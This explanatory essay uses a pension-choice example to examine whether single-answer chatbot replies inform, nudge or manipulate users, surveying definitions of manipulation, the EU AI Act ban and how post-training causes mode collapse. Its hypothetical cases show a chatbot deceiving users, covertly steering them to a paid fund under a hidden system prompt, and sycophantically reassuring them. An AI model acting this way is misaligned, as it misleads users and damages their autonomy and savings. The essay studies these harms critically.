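# Nudging, manipulation and human agency when language models give a single answer

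## What do nudging, manipulation and human agency mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to what someone types. Chatbots run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine, a colleague or a paid adviser. Many of those questions have several defensible answers, yet the reply often contains only one. The terms used to discuss whether such a reply informs, nudges or manipulates a person come from two older fields, behavioural economics and moral philosophy.

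Suppose Ruth has just started a job, and her employer's pension scheme offers twelve funds. She asks a chatbot which to choose, and it replies with one fluent paragraph that recommends one fund and does not mention the other eleven. This may be excellent advice, but it may also reflect a commercial deal or a quirk of the model's training text, and the paragraph could read exactly the same in each case.

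### Nudges and defaults

Choice architecture is how options are arranged and presented to someone who has to choose. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) illustrate it with an imaginary director of school catering who changes where the food is placed but not what is on the menu. What the children eat depends partly on whether the carrots or the French fries are at eye level. She cannot avoid influencing them, because the food has to go somewhere, so no design is neutral. Doctors who describe treatments and parents who describe schools are also "choice architects", mostly without realising it.

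A nudge is any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", which matters a good deal for chatbots. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not.

The best-known nudge is the default, the option a person gets if she does nothing further. A new phone arrives with a ringtone already set, and many people keep it. Pensions are the standard serious example. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes three ways an employer can handle enrolment: enrol everyone and let them opt out, enrol nobody and let them opt in, or require each employee to choose before going on. Either default can count as a nudge. The order of the options can still affect the result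 when employees are required to choose, even though that method looks neutral, and only experiments can show by how much.

Ruth's paragraph works like a default, though not strictly one, because nothing happens to her money until she fills in a form. If she asks nothing further, the fund it names may be the only one she considers. It could count as a nudge, since it removes no option and Ruth could see the other eleven funds by typing one more sentence. But an influence is easy to avoid only for someone who knows there is something to avoid. Koralus raises a similar worry about enrolment forms, because employees who never look at them get their choice back only by taking the time to do so. Ruth knows there are twelve funds, but someone who asked the same chatbot how to save for old age and got the name of one fund might not know there was a list.

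### One answer from a black box

A reply like Ruth's is a single-answer output, meaning that it gives one answer or recommendation and shows alternatives only if the user asks. The nearest older parallel is the search engine. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, treats a page of search results as choice architecture because searchers are free to look through hundreds of thousands of ranked pages but in practice visit those on the first page or two. Whoever sets the ranking therefore influences which pages people visit. Searchers can still see the other results, though, and can open the fourth link if the first looks like an advertisement. A single-answer output initially shows only the equivalent of the top result.

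The model is also a black box to Ruth, meaning a system whose inner workings, instructions or reasons the user cannot inspect. It produced the fund's name by a calculation over a mass of numbers, which nobody can read as they would read an argument. The company behind the chatbot may have given it instructions that she never sees. If she asks why it chose that fund, it will write a reason, but she cannot check whether that reason played any part in the choice. She cannot inspect a human adviser's mind either, but she can ask him about commissions, look him up in a professional register, and find out what he told her neighbour.

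### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Nudging is only one way to move a person toward a fund. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, set it beside the others, and each has a version in Ruth's case:

1. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject. The chatbot gives the yearly charge on each fund, works out what the difference comes to over thirty years, and leaves Ruth to check the sum.
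2. Nudging alters the choice architecture. The chatbot lists all twelve funds and puts the cheapest first.
3. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. On its operator's instructions, the chatbot tells her that the fund has never had a losing year, when it has had four.
4. Coercion restricts the options by force or threat. Her employer tells her to pick the fund or look for another job.
5. Manipulation bypasses or impairs her reasoning. The chatbot dwells on pensioners who cannot heat their homes until Ruth, thoroughly frightened, signs up for whatever is in front of her.

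Every sentence in that last reply could be true. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without deceiving. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, describes a television drama in which an advertising man sells a slide projector by showing pictures of a once-happy family and talking about nostalgia, without telling any ordinary lie about the projector.

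Researchers often use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing a belief or an action, including manipulation. An experiment that finds a model persuasive in this wide sense therefore does not by itself show whether the model influenced people through evidence or through fear.

Some ethicists place manipulation on a spectrum between rational persuasion and coercion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that other kinds of influence also fall between the two, so manipulation needs a more specific definition. For example, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview offers no argument and makes no threat, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation.

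### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, propose that manipulation is hidden influence, which works in ways people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They hold that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to the victim's autonomy, beyond any money she loses. This definition fits Ruth's worry well, since a commission she knows nothing about would be a clear case.

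The view that manipulation must be hidden doesn't fit nagging well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor the aim, yet people commonly count nagging as manipulative. A defender can reply that a parent who recognizes the pressure can weigh it like anything else, so giving in shows weakness rather than manipulation. This reply is consistent, but it gives up a common use of the word. Applying the view to chatbots also requires deciding what must be hidden. Klenk mentions the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence came about. If the last must be hidden, any machine-written text without a label is manipulative, even if its advice is sound.

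An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, and very little else. It leaves out guilt trips, for example, because someone who yields to one has usually thought about it a good deal. So philosophers broaden the idea to include any non-rational influence on a decision, but then the job candidate who wears a good suit again counts as a manipulator.

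Sunstein looks for a middle position. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He admits that "sufficiently" is open-ended and thinks it should be. In Ruth's case, the question becomes how much deliberation a decision about a pension deserves. That seems like the right question, but nobody has a way to measure the answer.

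The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by its intended effect on the victim's mind. In his 1996 account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Noggle later called the result a "faulty mental state", a phrase that Akbulut and colleagues use in their own definition. His account is useful for thinking about single answers because it allows for manipulation through the selection of information. If a paragraph describes a fund's high ten-year return but omits its charges, everything in it could be true and easy for Ruth to look up, yet it could still focus her attention on the wrong thing.

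Emotional blackmail is hard to explain on this account. Suppose a friend tells Ruth that he will end the friendship unless she does as he wishes, and he means it. Her beliefs about her situation are all true, and her dismay is appropriate. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that pressure induces a different mistake, weakness of will: she gives in against her own better judgement. That surely describes some people who give in, but others judge, perhaps correctly, that the friendship is worth more than the point at issue.

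Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will capture every case, but the choice of definition still matters. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which light up some things and leave others dark. An engineer who equates manipulation with hidden influence will work on labels, while one who equates it with pressure will look at tone and persistence. The limited common ground is that manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether it must also be hidden or intended.

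Manipulation also doesn't have to end badly. Even the frightened Ruth may have ended up in the best of the twelve funds. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which depends on how things turn out for the person.

### Agency and autonomy

On most views, manipulation damages human agency, which is a person's capacity to form beliefs and goals by her own judgement, choose among options she understands, and act on the choice. Many writers call much the same thing autonomy, but Koralus distinguishes the two. By agency he means effectiveness, the power to cope with one's decisions at all. By autonomy he means self-rule, where the priorities one acts on are one's own. A person overwhelmed by pension brochures has too little agency in his sense. A person who lets a recommendation system settle everything may become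 very effective but lose her autonomy, a condition he calls "autocomplete for life". The broader definition of human agency given above covers both.

Yeung describes the model case of an autonomous decision as one in which a competent, fully informed person deliberates and can justify the result by reasons she has identified and endorsed. If we add the freedom to opt out that Thaler and Sunstein insist on, agency needs four things. Ruth must have options, meaning more than one fund that she knows about and could really choose. She must have the relevant information, such as charges and risk. She must have reasons she can examine, because a verdict alone would give her nothing to disagree with. And she must be able to revise her decision and move her money if her circumstances change or she changes her mind.

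Nobody meets this standard for every decision, and trying would be exhausting. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, argues that people with little time and attention exercise their agency by relying on defaults. His rough test is to compare the effort of deciding with the harm a mistake would do. Keeping a phone's factory ringtone is fine by this test, but a default pension is a harder case because deciding is tedious and mistakes are expensive.

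The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that what makes manipulation wrong has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators do not take away their victims' choices and typically count on them to choose. Manipulation and deception are also part of good areas of life, such as courtship. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that false beliefs about how to reach one's goals make one less able to reach them, whether or not they affect one's power to choose. This reply seems sufficient for pensions. Ruth wants a decent income at seventy, and she could lose some of it through a choice that is entirely hers but based on a misunderstanding.

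### The dispute over nudges

A pension default helps busy employees, and it works partly because they don't get round to changing it. Critics of nudging object to this reliance on inertia. Yeung argues that many nudges deliberately bypass rational decision-making and exploit people's cognitive weaknesses, which expresses contempt for them even when the aim is good. In medicine, for example, a surgeon can describe the same risk as a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

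Sunstein has several replies, some stronger than others. Many nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, are plain information that helps people reason. Others are visible, since diners can see where the fruit is. He concedes that diners may not know why it is there, but cites studies in which telling people about a default generally did not reduce its effect. He also concedes that some imaginable nudges would be manipulative. Sunstein (2015) gives the boldest version of another reply, that nudging is inevitable, in *The Ethics of Nudging*. He argues that nature and the weather nudge people and that governments and firms cannot avoid doing so, which makes it pointless to object to nudging as such.

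That last argument is the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample, in which a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people and takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. He could have avoided that shove, even though some bumping was inevitable. Koralus also disputes the premise. The streets of many old cities developed gradually, and he sees nothing to gain from calling the result urban planning. He adds that researchers find large framing effects only with difficulty, so people make many choices in much the same way however the options are worded.

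In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) hold that policy-makers who intervene on purpose take on responsibilities, even if some influence on people's choices is inevitable. But they agree with nudging's defenders that it is not necessarily manipulation, and they use a test of transparency to show this. Transparency should not be the only consideration, however. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For example, someone who dislikes carrots will walk past them whether or not she knows who put them there.

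Sunstein therefore has to defend nudges case by case. His defence works well for cafeterias because the food is all in view and a diner who wants the brownie can reach for it. He writes that if anything about automatic enrolment is hidden, "there is a problem". Ruth can easily opt out too, but her paragraph doesn't show her the other options.

### The hypernudge

A cafeteria counter is also the same for everyone. Yeung calls a nudge that uses data to continually adapt to the individual a "hypernudge". She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps. The app suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app suggests another based on the car's new position and live traffic, which the driver is also free to ignore.

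The difference lies in the feedback. The system adjusts what a person sees based on their behaviour, sends data back to the choice architect, who can use them for other purposes, and adjusts again based on trends across the whole population. A single hypernudge can also reach millions of people at once. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale would stifle the scattered trial and error by which people find out what is true, and he calls it "a kind of soft totalitarianism". That phrase is strong for something a user can ignore, but the worry about trial and error does not depend on it. If everyone in Ruth's firm asks the same chatbot and takes the same fund, nobody there learns much about the other eleven funds.

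Sunstein often uses the GPS device as an example of an innocent nudge because it openly guides the driver to a place she chose. Yeung focuses on the data and commercial interests behind such guidance. Sunstein probably has the stronger argument about driving, since the driver will know within the hour whether the route was any good, but Ruth will have to wait about thirty years to find out about her fund.

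A chatbot is not automatically a hypernudge. It does adapt to the user, so if Ruth mentions that the stock market makes her nervous, its next paragraph can take that into account. Whether data also go back to someone who uses them to adjust later answers depends on the service. Yeung's definition also includes a purpose, because the choice architect sets up the options to steer people in a direction the architect prefers. If the chatbot named a fund only because the name was common in its training text, it may push everyone who asks towards the same fund, even though no one has a preference about where Ruth puts her pension.

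## Can a model manipulate someone if nobody meant it to?

If a model recommended a fund to Ruth because of a secret commission, most people would call it manipulation. It is harder to know what to call the same recommendation when it results from an accident in training, because nobody intended to mislead her, yet she could be misled in the same way and lose the same money.

One way to sort such cases is into nudging, purposeful manipulation and unintended manipulation. In purposeful manipulation, a developer, operator, advertiser or other party deliberately uses a model to manipulate people. Unintended manipulation is influence that works like manipulation but arises from training data or training methods without anyone intending it.

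These labels overlap. "Nudge" describes the form an influence takes, while "purposeful" and "unintended" describe its origin, so an operator can deliberately manipulate people through a default. Intent also comes in degrees. Klenk borrows a case from the designer Harry Brignull, in which a website owner switches on automated A/B testing. The software shows visitors different versions of a page and adopts whichever sells best. If the winning version makes a subscription very tedious to cancel, the owner wanted more sales but didn't choose that way of getting them. Intent can also change over time. Once a company learns that its chatbot favours one fund, and leaves it alone because the fund is a good customer, the favouritism is no longer unintended.

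### Four replies to Ruth

Four versions of the pension reply help to show where the definitions part company.

1. The open default. The chatbot recommends the scheme's cheap index fund, explains why it suits most people who are starting out, and puts a link to the other eleven funds directly underneath.
2. The paid fund. A fund company secretly pays the operator. The operator's system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that Ruth doesn't see, tells the model to recommend that company's fund.
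3. The familiar fund. Nobody has paid anyone. One fund's name appears far more often than the others in the text the model learned from, and so it appears in the reply.
4. The reassuring reply. Ruth writes that she has more or less settled on a fund but is a little worried about the charges. The chatbot tells her that she has chosen sensibly and can stop worrying. During post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant by means of examples, human ratings and rewards, raters had given higher marks to replies that made them feel better. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

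Suppose the index fund charges 0.2% a year, and the paid fund, the familiar fund and the fund Ruth had settled on all charge 1.2%.

### From deliberate plans to training objectives

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. The paid fund fits this definition because the operator has a plan and hides it. The familiar fund doesn't fit, and neither does the reassuring reply unless a model can act deliberately. But they measure how often a model manipulates by counting manipulative cues in what it writes, including in conversations where it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues. That count would be the same whether or not the cues were deliberate.

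An earlier DeepMind paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), does not rely on intent. It points out that nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI system intends, and that asking the system doesn't help because we wouldn't know whether to trust its answer. Its approach comes from biology, where an animal's signal can be deceptive without the animal planning anything. For example, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes benefits when a bird mistakes it for a wasp.

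Kenton and colleagues define a system's reply as manipulative if two conditions hold. The person responds in a way that benefits the system, and she does so for at least one of these reasons: the reply bypassed her rational deliberation, put her in a faulty mental state, or pressured her by making her worse off if she refused. "Benefit" means a better score on the system's training objective. They include the benefit condition to separate manipulation from error. Errors have many causes, including chance, and nobody can remove them all, but designers can change what a system benefits from.

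The reassuring reply meets both conditions, because it gives Ruth false confidence and wins her approval, which training rewarded. The familiar fund counts as an error, because nothing Ruth does with her money affects how well the model predicts text. The paid fund is the most blatant of the four cases, but on a strict reading it doesn't meet the definition unless the operator also trained the model on sales, because the commission benefits the operator rather than the model. Kenton and colleagues set malicious use aside and write about designers' accidents, so this is a limit on the scope of their definition more than a mistake in it. But their definition still has to be used alongside one based on intent.

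### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that looking only at the training objective is too narrow. A model trained to predict internet text may learn manipulation from the manipulative passages in its data. They offer four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than a single definition.

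A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have raised its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition of intent makes no claim about minds or moral status. The system's influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. One test for harm compares how the person fares with how she would have fared without the system's action.

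Carroll and colleagues' method for finding incentives shows why the familiar fund differs from the reassuring reply. It uses a causal diagram that runs from what the system does to the reward it gets. If a path between the two passes through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state. For the reassuring reply, the path goes from the reply to the rater's mood, then to the rating, and then to the reward. For the familiar fund, the path goes from the model's guess at the next word to the word that actually came next in the training text, without passing through a reader. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied such diagrams to language models, and a diagram of a real training process would be much more complicated.

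An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore find intent useful for separating a steady pattern from a fluke. During training, a system may try out actions more or less at random, and one of them might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Without a condition about intent, that one action would count as manipulation. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. One suggestion is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. If raters began to reward warnings about charges, and the model switched from comfort to warnings, that would suggest that the comfort had served to win approval. This is a loose test, since a great many trained systems would adapt in the same way.

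### Indifference and effect

Klenk argues that someone can manipulate without wanting to trick anyone. He defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect through a method that wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. A manipulator uses whatever works, which can include the truth. Klenk compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true.

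The definition can apply to machines because Klenk allows "aim" to mean function. A "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designer intended. He also suggests a test, which compares what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to give this person reasons. A reply written to give Ruth reasons would have mentioned the 1.2% charge, so the reassuring reply fails this test.

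The open default causes some trouble for Klenk's account, because an employer who relies on people's inertia isn't revealing reasons to them. The default avoids counting as manipulation only because an explanation comes with it. The familiar fund is an even harder case. Klenk excludes purely accidental influence, but he also wants to include manipulation that emerges from systems that reproduce text whether or not it is true, and it isn't clear that he can do both. He admits that his account risks making all generative AI manipulative by definition, which would erase the distinction he is trying to draw.

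Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, adopts a very wide definition of AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The change may be slight and gradual, and it need not be harmful. Intent is irrelevant, because Cheong wants to look at outcomes and everyone who contributed to them. The paid fund, the familiar fund and the reassuring reply all count as manipulation under this definition.

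None of these five papers discusses pension funds, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| | Open default | Paid fund | Familiar fund | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No, unless a model can act deliberately |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Only if training rewarded sales | No, an error | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues | Open and harmless | Covert and harmful; the operator has the intent | Covert and harmful, with no incentive or intent | Covert and harmful, with an incentive; intent uncertain |
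| Klenk | No, if it is there to inform | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Cheong | No, if Ruth understands why she sees it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Is every biased source a manipulator?

If influence without full awareness counts as manipulation, then nearly everyone manipulates other people. The term would cover Ruth's uncle, who recommends the fund he has because it is the only one he has heard of, and an old guidebook that sends every visitor to the same restaurant. Cheong's definition applies only to interactions with AI, but that choice of subject doesn't explain why the chatbot's influence would count as manipulation and the uncle's would not.

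Other broad definitions have the same problem. Kenton and colleagues concede that theirs includes a story that plays on the emotions and a joke that depends on a brief false belief. Carroll and colleagues object to proposals that treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Their example is a program that chooses the order of pupils' maths exercises solely to change what the pupils believe about maths. Broad definitions also give engineers so much to design against that they will have trouble deciding what to do first.

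Defenders of an intent-free definition reply that harm and responsibility don't depend on motive. Ruth pays the same extra charge whether a bribe or a quirk of the data led her to the fund. A restaurant that carelessly poisons its customers is responsible even if it meant them no harm. Whether this settles the question depends on how far the word "manipulate" implies intent. It seems to fall somewhere between "mislead", which people can do by accident, and "lie", which they can't.

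The reply is right about harm and responsibility, but it doesn't show that the familiar fund example is manipulation. If responsibility doesn't depend on motive, it needn't depend on whether we call the example manipulation either. We can call it a bias and still expect the company to correct it.

The reassuring reply is a better reason to keep the term "unintended manipulation". Training kept that style of reply because of its effect on people, so selection played the role that a plan plays for a human manipulator. The model would have named the familiar fund, by contrast, even if no person had ever read or rated one of its replies. A reasonable test, then, is whether the effect on people helps explain why the reply is the way it is. An exception arises if most of the training text about the familiar fund was sales copy. The reply may then repeat the salesman's urgency along with the name,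 exposing Ruth indirectly to a technique that somebody once designed to influence people.

### Who is responsible?

If manipulation requires a deliberate plan, the planners are responsible for it. In the paid fund case, they are the operator who took the money and the company that paid it. On this view, nobody manipulates anyone in the cases of the familiar fund and the reassuring reply, although somebody may have been careless.

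Kenton and colleagues treat manipulative behaviour as a possible result of misspecification, a gap between what the designer wanted and what the designer told the system to pursue. This view helpfully suggests a repair. Among other things, they propose that someone outside the conversation judge the replies, since a person who has just been soothed by a reply will find it hard to mark it down for soothing her. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible when their systems behave in ways they didn't foresee, and that talk of a system's intent should not excuse them.

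On Klenk's view, anyone who adopts an effective method without caring whether it gives people reasons can be to blame. That includes the owner of the website with the automated test, and it would include a company that trained its model on approval ratings and checked nothing else. He also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence puts too much of the burden on victims, because it encourages telling people to get better at spotting manipulation when it would be better to regulate those who do it.

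Cheong spreads responsibility along a supply chain of the people who wrote the training text, the company that trained the model, the firms that adapted it and the users themselves. This describes the causes fairly well but doesn't help much in assigning blame, since people who once posted cheerful comments about a fund on a forum hardly owe Ruth compensation. Cheong agrees that courts will handle such cases badly because they look for a culpable party after the damage is done. Cheong instead proposes standing oversight, with review boards modelled on those for human-subjects research and ethics rules for developers like those for doctors and lawyers.

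It seems better to ask who could have found the slant and changed it. For the familiar fund and the reassuring reply, that is mainly the company that trained the model, which can ask it the pension question ten thousand times and count the answers. The operator can do some of this too, but Ruth can't detect a slant from the single answer she gets.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European law addresses the question of intent in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It is still in force. An amending regulation of July 2026 added further bans to Article 5, which became applicable on 2 December 2026, but these concern fake nude images and child sexual abuse material, according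 to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

A case must meet four conditions to fall under Article 5(1)(a):

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
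4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first draft covered only systems meant to modify behaviour, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Legislators later widened it by adding the words "or the effect". But they left "purposefully" in the second condition, and that word is in tension with "effect" in the third.

Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the purpose to manipulate can lie in the technique or the system, so the Act's ban covers systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulative techniques, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or because it gets good ratings from people by manipulating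 them. "Merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission calls the guidelines non-binding and leaves their authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

If Ruth works in the EU, the open default is almost certainly lawful. The Act does not exempt all nudges, since *Recital 29* mentions nudging people in ways that impair their autonomy. But under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each, and the open default gives Ruth a reason and a link to the other options.

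The paid fund is the most likely of the four to fall under the ban. The operator has the objective, hides it, and gets a decision that Ruth would probably not have made if she had known. It is less clear whether the harm is significant. If Ruth pays in €2,400 a year for thirty years, and the investments grow by 5% a year before charges, she ends up with about €154,000 in the index fund and about €130,000 in the paid one. Financial loss counts as harm under the guidelines, but they set no minimum amount. The factors they list are severity, the number of people affected, how vulnerable those people are, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone. Ruth can move her money as soon as she discovers the commission, but she may not discover it for decades.

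The European Commission also wants the ban read narrowly because the fines are so large, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ordinary consumer law might serve Ruth better. It only requires that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts that decision.

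The company can't defend the reassuring reply by saying that nobody intended it. One example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise excessively without rest or water. If it exploits their vulnerabilities and some of them are likely to be seriously harmed, the ban applies even though the provider meant to make them healthier. Telling Ruth that her fund is fine is much milder. An authority would have to show that the reply appreciably impaired her decision, not merely that it failed to improve it. A company that had tested its model for sycophancy and trained it to flatter less would also have a good defence, so the outcome could depend as much on what the company did beforehand as on what happened to Ruth.

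The familiar fund example would very probably fall outside the rule, because the model hasn't deployed a technique unless it has copied one from sales. In *Shaping Minds with Machines*, Kuenzler and Schmid use the term "communication bias" for presenting facts selectively and amplifying some perspectives over others. They conclude that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, directly addresses it.

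The harm threshold is a further obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues worry that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require that the effect on each individual be "material and significant". A slant that cost a million savers €200 each would cost €200 million in total and might still not meet that threshold.

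## Why does a language model give one answer?

Before a chatbot names one pension fund to Ruth, the model behind it assigns some probability to several. She sees only one because training has usually made one reply much more likely than the rest, the program draws a single reply at random, and the chat window shows only that reply.

### From many probabilities to one reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the conversation so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

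Suppose three of Ruth's funds are equally good, and when the model reaches the fund's name in its reply, it assigns a probability of 0.50 to Fund A, 0.30 to Fund B and 0.20 to Fund C. About half the people who ask will get Fund A, and about one in five will get Fund C. The model then writes the rest of the paragraph to fit the name it chose, so the case for Fund C will probably read as smoothly as the case for Fund A.

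Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, Fund A's share rises to about 0.66, and at 2 it falls to about 0.42. As the temperature approaches 0, everybody gets Fund A. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen level. With a level of 0.75, Fund C would drop out before the draw.

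Ruth sees the same paragraph whether Fund A had a probability of 0.95 or 0.35. People who build products on language models know this problem. One of those interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT so that she could see the rare outputs too. Ruth is unlikely to do this when she fills in a pension form.

### How post-training sharpens the spread

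If the probabilities really were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, Ruth would only have to ask two or three times to hear of another fund. Many models repeat themselves far more than that. Researchers call this mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers when many would be equally good. ("Mode" is the statistician's word for the commonest value.)

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Developers then train it on preferences. Raters compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher with the reward model. On its own, this could push the language model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from that score for drifting from a reference model, typically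 the language model as it was before this stage.

Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a reply y, r(y) for its reward, and p(y) for its probability after training. Training tries to maximise

average reward under p − β·KL(p‖p_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p_ref), is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over replies drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much drift costs. The best possible result is

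p(y) = p_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the right-hand side q(y) and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log q(y) − β·log p_ref(y) + β·log Z. When we put this into the quantity to be maximised, the p_ref terms cancel and leave β·log Z − β·KL(p‖q). Z doesn't depend on p, so training can do no better than make the remaining divergence zero, and that happens only when p equals q.

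*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two replies earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities where it was in the reference model, so a rare good answer stays rare. If their rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the gap. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend either of two funds before training, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, training makes that fund 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.01, it makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

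Reward models can give different scores to replies that people like equally. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of many replies and found that reward models' scores tracked the ratings less well among replies of similar quality. An arbitrary difference in score can then determine which reply nearly everyone gets.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but someone who asks once will almost certainly not see a reply that has a one in 22,000 chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward itself and treats the penalty as a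 restraint on it. The formula supports this reading, since the reward dominates as β shrinks.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a reason why equally good replies would earn unequal rewards in a consistent direction. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do so too, the reward contains a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log p_ref(y)

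Here r_true is the reply's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of p_ref, because exp((α/β)·log p_ref(y)) is the same thing as p_ref(y)^(α/β). The result is proportional to

p_ref(y)^(1+α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good replies the last factor is the same for all, so their probabilities end up proportional to p_ref(y)^(1+α/β).

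If α is twice β, the power is 3. The three funds' probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Fund A was two and a half times as likely as Fund C and is now more than fifteen times as likely, though no rater thought it a better fund. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect on these three answers.

The algebra holds, but the size of α is less certain. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. They checked whether raters also gave a higher mark for helpfulness to the reply that was more probable under a base model, which is a model trained on raw text with no post-training. Raters tended to do so, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Some of this preference may be deserved, since conventional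 sentences are often clearer. The study also measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to calculate how sharp a commercial model should be.

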